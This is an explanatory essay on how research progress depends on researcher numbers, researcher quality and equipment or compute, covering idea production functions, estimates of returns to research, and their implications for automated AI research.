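# Does Research Progress Depend on the Number of Researchers, Their Quality, or Computing Power and Equipment?

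## The question and how economists write it down

A research laboratory that wants more discoveries can hire twice as many researchers, hire better ones, or double its equipment. Equipment may mean microscopes and telescopes or, in artificial intelligence (AI), the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Governments face the same choice when they divide a science budget between salaries and machines. Economists began studying this question in the 1950s and 1960s, once they came to see that lasting growth in living standards comes more from new technology than from accumulating machines and buildings.

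In AI research, these inputs may soon grow at very different speeds. Suppose a company trains a model that can do a researcher's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the number of copies it can run depends on both its chips and the efficiency of its software, so a better algorithm adds researchers without adding chips. Chips have to be manufactured, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The number of these AI researchers could grow even faster. The company would speed up almost at once if discoveries come mostly from the number and skill of researchers, but if they come mostly from experiments, the new researchers would spend much of their time waiting for machines.

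### The equation

In the 1950s the economist Robert Solow modeled a country's output as the result of labor, capital (machines and buildings) and a multiplier for technology. Economists now call this multiplier total factor productivity. Solow attributed 87.5% of the rise in US output per worker between 1909 and 1949 to the multiplier and 12.5% to capital, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website.

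Solow did not try to explain where the multiplier came from. Paul Romer did so in 1990, with a model in which researchers produce ideas, and ideas differ from machines in that any number of people can use one at once. Romer assumed, partly for convenience, that a fixed number of researchers would raise technology by a fixed percentage every year. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research staff had multiplied during the twentieth century while growth had not sped up, and loosened the assumption with an extra exponent. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, still works with the resulting equation, and economists who study AI have taken it over. Whitfill and Wu write it in this form:

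dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is the level of technology in the field under study, such as the density of transistors on a chip or the total factor productivity of a country. For AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the basic text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed of progress, or how much A rises per year. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

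F is research effort, a single quantity that combines the number of researchers, their quality and their resources. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that combining these into one number assumes that a person, an AI system and an experiment all interact with existing knowledge in the same way. They measure the growth of F by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends equally on salaries and machines, and adds 4% more researchers and 8% more machines, its research effort grows by 6%. The weights are right only if the laboratory already divides its money to get the most research per dollar.

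The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. A positive φ means they make new discoveries easier, because researchers inherit better instruments and theories, while a negative φ means they make them harder, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If research effort is constant, the percentage growth of technology (A) slows when φ is below 1, stays the same when φ is exactly 1 (Romer's case), and rises when φ is above 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and A increases fourfold, the same effort adds twice as much to A each year as before, but A is four times as large, so its percentage growth is halved.

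λ (lambda) covers what happens when more people work at the same moment. Rival firms race for the same patent, or two laboratories run the same experiment without knowing of each other. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery; with λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by only 41%. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and the pooled statistical estimates that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, summarize suggest that it is fairly strong.

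In this literature, research productivity means the growth rate of A divided by research effort, not output per researcher. *Draft for comment* illustrates the difference with a sales team. Five salespeople each close $1 million of sales a year. The next year the firm has ten, each still closing $1 million, and it keeps doubling every year. Sales per person stay the same, but the growth rate of sales divided by the number of salespeople halves each year. Long-run records show falling research productivity in many fields, which is compatible with each researcher adding as much as their predecessors did.

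### The return to research

λ concerns a given moment. Over decades φ matters as well, and economists fold the two into one number, the return to research. The derivation takes three steps.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

Now suppose growth is steady, so that g_A stays constant. With φ below 1, the term A^(φ−1) shrinks as technology advances, at a rate of (1−φ) · g_A. The term F^λ rises at a rate of λ · g_F, where g_F is the growth rate of research effort. If their product is to stay constant, the fall in one must cancel the rise in the other:

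(1−φ) · g_A = λ · g_F

Rearranging gives the return to research:

r = λ/(1−φ) = g_A/g_F

Many papers write β for 1−φ, so r appears as λ/β. This ratio is the long-run percentage rise in the level of technology from 1% more research effort. Estimating it requires only two growth rates, which is useful when data are scarce.

With r = 1, research effort must grow 10% a year for technology to grow 10% a year, and with r = 0.5 it must grow 20%. If effort meant headcount alone and r were 1, a laboratory of 100 people would need about 260 ten years later to sustain 10% growth. Suppose instead that effort stayed constant, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, which also make r = 1. If technology started at 100 and gained 10 units a year, it would reach 200 after ten years, when the same 10 units would be a gain of only 5%.

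A sudden change in effort shows how λ and r differ. If effort in the same case doubles overnight and then resumes its 10% annual growth, progress jumps from 10% to 20% a year. The size of that jump depends on λ. Progress then drifts back to 10%, but technology ends up twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, a permanent gain whose size depends on r.

The equation may not hold when research inputs grow very quickly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that Jones built it for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated AI research could multiply its inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also doesn't limit how much work can be done in parallel. It implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five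 minutes, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Jones doubts that a laboratory of fixed size could sustain steady growth by employing ever better human researchers. Suppose each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5%. Twenty years of education then make that researcher more productive than an untrained person by a constant factor, and the next generation, with the same twenty years, gets the same factor. Better training therefore raises F only once. For quality to grow without end, people whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much per hour of study, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that. AI systems need not have this limit, since each generation can be more capable than the last, but Ho and Whitfill note that little is known about whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two researchers,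 ten, or fewer than two.

### Substitutes and complements

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another while everything else stays the same. Both exponents in the equation are elasticities of the rate of discovery, λ with respect to research effort and φ with respect to the existing level of technology.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. In a bakery, kneading machines and bakers are substitutes, because the machines do work that bakers would otherwise do by hand, and an owner who is short of one can use more of the other. An oven and a baker are complements, because once the oven is full a second baker adds hardly any bread. Suppose bakers' wages rise 10% relative to the price of machines. Then σ is about 2 if the owner responds by using 20% more machines per baker, and about 0.3 if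 the owner uses only 3% more.

The value 1 separates the two cases. When σ is above 1, growth in a single input can raise output without limit. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but doubling only one input less than doubles output. For AI research, the two inputs that matter most are researchers' thinking, whether human or artificial, and the computing power for experiments. If these are complements, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress only by a finite factor while computing power stayed fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this case.

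Whitfill and Wu give sensible arguments on both sides. More thought can replace some experiments, since careful researchers choose better tests and learn from small ones. But every idea must eventually be tested at realistic scale, which takes resources however much thought goes into it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest gathering evidence with a simple question, similar to the imaginary laboratory's choice above, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers of 50%, 50% and 100% would suggest substitutes, while 5%, 5% and 100% would suggest strong complements.

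### Three kinds of computing power

This question requires distinguishing between several uses of compute. The best known are training a model and running it. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, AI companies also use compute before the final training run of a released model to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release.

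AI companies use experimental compute to test ideas, training compute to produce the final model, and inference compute to run a finished model, whether it answers customers or works as a researcher inside the company. In a laboratory staffed by AI, inference compute limits how many researchers can work at once, training compute helps determine how able they are, and experimental compute is their equipment. All three can draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have less compute left for their experiments.

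### Why the evidence is hard to read

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they use proxies. Counting papers gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one. Citation counts correct for this by measuring how much attention a paper gets from other scientists, but that attention also depends on fashion and reputation. Patent counts change when the law changes, and some studies use them to measure research effort while others use them to measure its results. Economists infer total factor productivity from other figures, so it is less reliable than it looks. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, and another that puts growth near zero using a higher figure for China's output in 1978.

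Research effort is also hard to measure. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in a well-known study of research productivity, but they left it out because they could not total the research on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to the fall. In software, it is hard to decide whose work to count. A study of chess programs could count the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first number grows far faster. Ho and Whitfill note that a count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas that came from research on computer vision.

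These choices change r considerably. Suppose technology grows 10% a year, the number of researchers 5% and equipment 15%, with spending split evenly between researchers and equipment. Effort then grows 10% and r is 1, but a study that counted only researchers would report 2. The data can't always show which measure is right. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

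The second problem, which would remain even with perfect measurement, is that inputs move together. Good researchers win grants, grants buy equipment, and well-equipped laboratories attract good researchers. A comparison of laboratories will therefore show that those with better machines discover more, even if the machines contribute nothing and only the researchers matter. It would show the same if only the machines mattered, so adding more laboratories to the sample does not help separate the two effects.

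Economists can better estimate an input's effect when an event changes that input for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. They call this a natural experiment. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used two of them. The Nazi government's dismissal of scientists removed people, and the Allied bombing of the Second World War destroyed buildings and equipment. Because the bombers did not single out weak departments, lost facilities are the likely cause if the output of bombed departments fell relative to that of departments the bombs missed. This method is narrower than the long-run records because it measures what one department loses when part of an input disappears, while r concerns a whole field over decades, in which another laboratory may make the discovery that the damaged one missed.

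AI research has so far had few such accidents. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to run deliberate experiments, giving teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power or staff, and so would Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labor in place of human labor. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether an idea still works at the size of the largest models requires training a model of that size, and few organizations have the chips to do it.

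## Long-run records: more researchers, less progress from each

In 1950 fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers worked in research and development in the United States. By 1987 there were nearly a million, but income per person was growing at about the same rate. *Draft for comment* quotes these figures, which Jones used as evidence against Romer's model.

Research productivity could have fallen in the national totals because the economy makes far more products than it did in 1950. If all the additional researchers went to work on additional products, each product would have as many researchers as before and could improve at the same pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by looking at individual industries, products and firms as well as the whole economy. In every case it reports, research effort rose substantially and research productivity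 fell sharply.

### Counting "effective researchers"

Bloom and his co-authors compare each field's growth rate, such as the yearly percentage rise in corn yields, with a measure of its research effort. This lets them check whether research productivity stays constant, as it does in Romer's model.

Economists rarely have a count of researchers, so they divide R&D spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. If the average skilled wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people at that wage with no equipment, 50 people who each earn double, or 20 people at that wage with $8 million worth of machines. Because the measure combines headcount, quality and equipment, nothing calculated from it can show which of them produced the progress.

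Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) defend this choice in an early draft with the same title. Spending weights each input by its price, so if a growing field has to hire less talented people at lower pay, they add less to the total. The reason for dividing by a wage, even when much of the money buys machines, takes a few steps. Suppose new technology depends on everything a society spends on research, R, measured in goods:

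dA/dt = α · R

Here α is a constant. If society spends a fixed share s of its output Y on research, then R = s · Y. In the standard growth model, once capital grows in step with output, output is proportional to technology times the number of workers L, so Y = c · A · L, where c is another constant. Substituting this and dividing both sides by A gives:

g_A = α · c · (s · L)

The growth rate of technology now depends on s · L, which is roughly the number of workers the research budget could hire. As technology makes a country richer, research spending automatically rises, but so do wages, and dividing spending by wages removes the effect.

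The wage series is rough. Erdil and colleagues point out that for the US economy it is the mean earnings of men with at least four years of college, and that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

### Chips, crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth of about 35% a year held for roughly half a century. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk magazine on the study and its critics, they added up the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms from 1971 to 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same while research effort rose, research productivity fell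 by the same factor of 18, or about 7% a year.

Crop research followed a similar course at a much slower pace. Asterisk reports that yields of major US crops grew about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The 2017 draft estimates that research productivity for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell about 5% a year. It finds a similar rate of decline in medical research productivity, based on comparing research effort with the fall in deaths from all cancers and from breast cancer.

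To check that they had not just picked fields where new ideas were running out, the economists also used Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies. Its data are poorer but cover many more kinds of business. In the draft, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, by an average of 12% a year, with large differences between firms.

Bloom and colleagues found in the draft that research productivity had also fallen across the US economy as a whole. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth of total factor productivity had roughly halved, so research productivity was down by a factor of 48. Declines in every single field would not have been enough to show this, because people might keep inventing new technologies, such as the semiconductor, as older ones like the combustion engine run into diminishing returns, and that could hold overall research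 productivity steady. The measure of effort is loose, since it includes spending on software, music, books and films, but removing those could hardly reverse a change of this size.

*Draft for comment* describes two of the reasons economists have suggested for the decline in progress per researcher. Research may resemble a random search in which a find is useful only if it beats the best one so far, which becomes less likely as the best improves. A new drug, for example, has to outperform every older drug for the same disease. Alternatively, each generation may have to learn more before it reaches the frontier. The 2017 draft cites evidence that inventors are getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. The average ability of researchers may also have fallen as their number grew quickly, which could contribute to the decline.

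### High returns and falling productivity in the same field

When technology grows steadily, research productivity falls at exactly the rate at which effort grows. It fell about 7% a year for chips and about 5% a year for the whole economy, which makes the two look alike. The return to research, r, divides the growth of technology by the growth of effort, and by that measure they are very far apart:

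| | Growth of technology per year | Growth of effort per year | Return to research (r) | Growth of effort while technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 7% | 5 | 1.15-fold |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4.5% to 8% | 0.2 to 0.3 | 8-fold to 39-fold |
| US total factor productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.27 | 13-fold |

Erdil and colleagues calculated the figures for the whole economy by dividing one growth rate by the other. The same division gives the values for chips and crops. Bloom and his co-authors published a similar estimate for the whole economy. They assumed that λ is 1 and estimated 1−φ at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32.

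The last column explains how ideas can get harder to find even in a field that makes rapid progress. Chip research lost productivity quickly because chips improved quickly. Each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more research effort than the one before, but the industry went through more than 21 doublings in 43 years, and 15% compounded 21 times is about an 18-fold increase. The productivity of the whole economy took half a century to double once, while research effort grew 13-fold.

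Some of the gap between these values comes from units. Chip density is measured in transistors per area. If engineers counted transistors along one edge of the chip instead, the yearly growth rate and r would both be half as large, even though the researchers and chips were the same. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a series, its logarithm or its exponential is the best measure of technology. They suggest choosing the form in which exponential growth of effort eventually leads to exponential growth of technology. The r values of 5 for chips and 0.27 for the economy are therefore useful for forecasting each of them, but they are not evidence that a chip engineer is 18 times as useful as an average researcher.

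### Why percentage growth should be the benchmark

Whether research has become harder also depends on whether a researcher's output is measured in absolute or percentage gains. If λ = 1, an r of 5 implies that φ is 0.8, and a positive φ means that past discoveries in chipmaking made the next ones easier. Density rose about 3 million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so an effective researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Research productivity fell only because it is measured relative to the existing level of technology, which had risen even faster than the gain per researcher.

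The economist Brad DeLong raised this objection soon after the paper appeared. The paper adopts a "level-log specification," which compares percentage gains in technology with the number of researchers. In *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) wrote that ideas are becoming harder to find under that specification, "but why should that be the benchmark?" He added that an innovation naturally does less for people's well-being once they are already rich.

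The 2017 draft contains part of a reply. Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, partly because many growth models do so. In those models, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, so a subsidy that permanently increased their number would permanently raise the growth rate. The evidence counts against that, whatever one calls the ratio of growth to researchers. Percentage growth is also what most people mean when they ask whether living standards or computers will keep improving at the pace they are used to.

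DeLong is right about the title, though, because a reader could easily take it to mean that today's researchers accomplish less than their predecessors did. For chips, the opposite is true. His objection doesn't affect r, because calculating r requires the two growth rates but no judgment about what a researcher ought to achieve.

### How far the data support the estimates

A more damaging criticism concerns the data on research effort. Erdil and colleagues summarize a 2021 essay in which Alexey Guzey and co-authors argue that the findings don't hold under reasonable changes to how effort is measured, especially for Moore's Law. The paper's drafts give this some support. In the January 2017 draft, doubling chip density required 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By September, when DeLong quoted the abstract, the number was 18. Chip density grew at the same rate in both versions,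 so the whole difference comes from how the four economists counted research effort.

With the larger figure, effort grew about 10% a year instead of 7%, and r drops from 5 to about 3.5. Research productivity falls either way, and the return for chips stays far above the return for the economy, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size.

Erdil and colleagues tested whether measured research effort helps to predict US productivity growth at all. They added random fluctuations to the equation, fitted it to yearly data from 1948 to 2014, and compared it with a version in which λ is zero, meaning that effort has no influence. Including effort improved the fit so little that chance alone would produce as large an improvement about 13% of the time. When they refitted the equation to 100 random resamplings of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research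 slows progress. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of effort affects productivity, and that anyone who believes it does must have independent reasons.

However, the test could easily miss a real effect of research, because the number of researchers and productivity both rose smoothly for most of the period. The correlation between their logarithms is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the 67-year series therefore gives about as much information for telling λ and φ apart as three unrelated years would. The result is a reason to trust the precise estimates less, but not to think that research is useless.

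The same correlation makes it impossible to separate λ from φ. With productivity growing 1.41% a year and effort 5.15%, a λ of 1 requires a φ of about −2.7, and a λ of 0.5 requires a φ of about −0.8. Both pairs give an r of 0.27 and fit a history of steady growth equally well. But they predict different results from a sudden jump in research effort, because its immediate effect depends on λ.

The ratio r is easier to estimate than its parts. Assuming λ is positive, Erdil and colleagues estimate r for the US economy at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. Without that assumption, some resamplings give values so extreme that the standard error is uninformative.

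### Whether ideas or growth became scarcer

Total factor productivity fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983. Americans presumably did not lose technical knowledge in those years, so the measure must reflect something besides ideas. In Asterisk's example, an improved seed doesn't raise yields if farmers haven't heard of it or consider it too risky to plant. Researchers who infer ideas from yields would then conclude that the research had failed.

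Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to avoid this by separately measuring how many ideas firms get from their research, using patents as the measure of ideas, and how much growth firms get from their patents. They matched US patents to confidential census records on private-sector firms from 1977 onward. In aggregate, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern that Bloom and his co-authors found.

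Fort and colleagues found no decline in the first link. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Asterisk, reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the increase for the average firm at 50%, but with so much variation that we can be confident only that the ratio did not fall. Firms might have been patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthrough patents per dollar also rose, roughly threefold according to Asterisk.

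Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when its R&D spending changes. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 1% obtained about 0.26% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it obtained 0.48% more. Both figures are below 1%, so firms still had diminishing returns, but these became milder over time. They don't present this as proof of cause and effect, since a promising opportunity could raise both spending and patents.

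The second link also held up. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined, particularly after 2002. Asterisk attributes this to markets that have become worse at rewarding innovative firms, citing research in which less productive companies gained market share from more productive ones. Fort and colleagues mention that firms may instead be learning less from one another's ideas, in which case part of the problem would lie in research.

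The choice of firms explains some of the disagreement. Bloom and his co-authors studied publicly traded companies. Among such companies, Fort and colleagues also found that patents per R&D dollar fell over time, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even there. These companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, so a study of them alone leaves out a growing part of American invention.

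The two studies also define productivity differently. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per dollar, whereas Bloom and his co-authors use the percentage growth of technology per unit of effort. If λ = 1 in the equation, ideas per unit of effort rise whenever φ is above 0, and percentage growth per unit of effort falls whenever φ is below 1. Both findings would therefore hold for any φ between 0 and 1, such as the value of 0.8 for chips.

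The conflict is real for the whole economy, because the published estimate implies a φ of about −2.1. If Fort and colleagues are right, that estimate wrongly includes the effect of obstacles that arise after the research is done, and the true return to research is higher than 0.3. Their argument depends on patents being a representative sample of ideas. They concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that the ideas firms keep secret or cannot patent may matter more for growth and may have become scarcer. Their argument is also weaker against the chip result, because transistor density does not depend on how well customers use the chips.

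Neither side settles whether people or equipment limited research progress. Fort and colleagues mention recent papers that treat researchers and research equipment as complements, so that ideas become harder to find when equipment falls behind. Bloom and his co-authors could not have detected this effect, because their measure adds researchers and equipment together.

### Returns to research in software

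Software is the closest historical parallel to AI research, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of it. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have recorded its strength after each improvement since 2013. They converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting 100 points on the chess rating scale as roughly a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of test runs per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. Unusually, this measure counts only experiments and leaves out the people who think of them.

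The number of tests grew 23% a year and efficiency grew 55%. Dividing efficiency growth by test growth gives an r of 2.4, while the full equation gives 0.83. The simple division works only if growth has settled into a steady state, and it attributes all the progress to the growth in testing, even though a constant number of tests would also have improved the program for some time. The same caution applies to the values for chips and crops in the table above.

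The number of tests fluctuated, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate the two exponents separately, which they couldn't do for the economy. They estimated λ at 0.39 and φ at 0.52, which means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. A relationship this strong between testing and progress would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. But volunteers may run more tests when they sense that improvements are near, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

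For each of the other four fields, they had only one figure, the average speed of progress over several years. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r and with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject.

| Field | Measure of effort | Growth of efficiency | Return to research (r) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Test runs | 55% a year | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
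| Computer vision | Authors | Doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | Doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | Authors | Doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | Authors | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. They are valid only if the equation is correct, which a single observation can't test. The highest value, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis because Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of progress. They relied on another team's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and assigned the algorithms the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law.

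Counting authors also leaves out the computing power they used for experiments, so it overstates r wherever that power grew faster than the number of authors, as one would expect in computer vision after 2012. The median estimate is above 1 in all four fields where the input is measured by authors. It is below 1 in the one field where the input is measured by experiments, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. With so few cases, the gap between the two groups could come from the choice of measure as easily as from the fields themselves. Most of these estimates are still well above the 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole economy, so economy-wide figures are probably too pessimistic for software.

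If AI systems caused a single jump in research effort, these records imply that progress would speed up only temporarily. In a field with Stockfish's exponents, where effort has been growing 23% a year and progress has settled at the matching rate of 19%, a tenfold overnight increase in effort would raise progress to about 47% a year. If effort then stayed at its new level, progress would drop below 19% within about seven years. If effort instead resumed growing 23% a year, progress would slow toward 19% without falling below it, and the field would end up nearly seven times as advanced as it would have been without the jump. Progress would stay permanently faster only if research effort kept growing faster than it did before the jump.

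## How unequal researchers are, and whether expansion lowers their average quality

A headcount treats researchers as interchangeable, and a count weighted by spending assumes that pay reflects what each of them contributes. Publication records suggest that researchers differ enormously. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka examined how many papers individual scientists had written. Most had published very little and a few had published a great deal, a regularity that *The Bibliometric Literature on Scopus and WoS* lists among the early results of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. The usual form of Lotka's law is:

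f(n) = f(1) / n²

Here f(n) is the number of authors who have written exactly n papers. Suppose 100 scientists in a small field have written one paper each. The law predicts 25 authors with two papers, 11 with three, 4 with five and 1 with ten. If nobody has written more than ten, the field has about 155 authors and 293 papers. The 13 authors with at least five papers are 8% of the field and wrote 29% of its papers. The skew grows with the size of the field. If 10,000 authors have written one paper each and the most prolific author has written 100, the 6% of authors with at least ten papers wrote about 45% of the total. The exponent of 2 is approximate.

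### Giants and the crowd

Someone who writes many papers may still contribute little. An older dispute is about whose work later discoveries build on. The "Newton" view, named after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, is that leading scientists build mainly on other leading scientists. The "Ortega" view is that top research rests on a mass of ordinary work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", in the translation printed by The Spectator (1972). A government that accepts the Newton view would concentrate its money on a few scientists, but if the Ortega view is right, this could deprive them of the ordinary work they build on.

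Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's claim on physics by looking at whom physicists cite. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) they concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. Even minor papers relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. This counts against Ortega's claim, because if he were right, ordinary researchers should at least use each other's work.

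In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 and the 9.8 million references in them to papers published since 1996, and ranked both the citing and the cited papers by citation count. If Newton is right, papers in the top 1% should cite earlier top-1% papers more often than middling papers do. If Ortega is right, top papers and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. If scientific success is mostly chance, there should be no relationship between a paper's rank and the ranks of the papers it cites.

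The results supported the Newton hypothesis in all four broad fields studied, most clearly in the life and health sciences and least clearly in the social sciences. Bornmann and his co-authors also considered whether authors lazily cite papers that are already famous. They repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would collect, and the pattern hardly changed.

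This rules out one kind of imitation, but authors in 2003 could still recognize a famous name on a new paper. A fashionable topic could produce the same pattern, because the many people working on it cite one another's papers and raise their citation counts. Bornmann and colleagues concede that a notable share of the references in top papers went to middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. Citations also don't record technical assistance, which is a serious gap because Ortega was writing about experimental science.

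I think the Newton side has the better evidence on which papers scientists use, but its evidence that science could manage with far fewer people is much weaker.

Suppose every researcher has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of making an important discovery. Nearly all of them will make none, and the few who do will look exceptionally talented, though nobody could have picked them out beforehand. Doubling the number of researchers would still double the number of discoveries on average, because the new researchers would have the same chance as the existing ones. A direct test of whether particular researchers are exceptional would have to measure what their field loses without them, which is possible when eminent scientists die early.

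### Why skewed output does not prove skewed ability

Chance alone can make equal researchers look unequal. If 1,000 people of identical ability each had a 1% chance of a breakthrough every year, after thirty years about 740 of them would have had none and 36 would have had two or more. Those 36 would hold a quarter of all the breakthroughs. Modest differences in skill can also produce very unequal results if they multiply. If a discovery takes ten steps and one researcher is 20% better than another at each, the better one will produce about six times as much.

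Early success also brings advantages that lead to more success. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the introduction of the first citation database. For technical reasons, it covered only certain journals and years, so universities could see only some of a scientist's citations. The visible citations strengthened the match between highly cited scientists and highly ranked departments. If departments had already known how good everyone was, visible and hidden citations would have predicted equally well where scientists ended up. The database helped universities find talent, but two scientists with equally influential work could end up with different colleagues and resources because of which journals it covered.

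A good PhD department itself seems to raise its graduates' output. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) found that economists with PhDs from the top eight US schools produced 60% to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than similar graduates of other US programs. Connections to journal editors and the influence of fellow students did not appear to explain the gap. Better training might explain it, although admissions committees may also have seen talent that the comparison did not account for.

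Separating ability from these advantages requires a measure of ability taken before a career begins. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. About 8% of the participants between 1981 and 2000 won gold medals, 16% silver and 24% bronze, according to Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*. Participants with higher scores later contributed more to mathematics, and medalists tended to be more productive than other mathematicians with PhDs. This is hard to explain by later luck or reputation. However, a high score might itself help a student get into a better university or gain confidence, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they cannot test for this directly.

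Agarwal and Gaule also found that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries who had the same scores as teenagers. Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, so a shortage of laboratories is an unlikely cause. Education, jobs and the pull of better-paid work are more plausible causes.

### How expansion can dilute ability

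Suppose ten people could do research, and the best would produce ten ideas a year, the next nine, and so on down to one. A field that employs the best two gets 19 ideas a year, or 9.5 per person. If it expands to the best six, it gets 45, or 7.5 per person. The number of researchers has tripled while the number of ideas has risen only 2.4-fold. An economist who looked only at the number of researchers would conclude that ideas had become harder to find, although output per person fell only because the added researchers were less productive.

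In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that this effect cut the average ability of US researchers by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. In their 2024 draft, they estimated a fall of 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labor force working in research rose from 0.6% to 1.4% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. The share of graduates who went into research fell.

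Nobody observes ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. They count as researchers the scientists and engineers who report research or development as their main activity. Earnings among these researchers became more unequal, as one would expect if less able people had joined the most able. Ekerdt and Wu also followed people who changed jobs, assuming that they had already been close to choosing the other job. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher.

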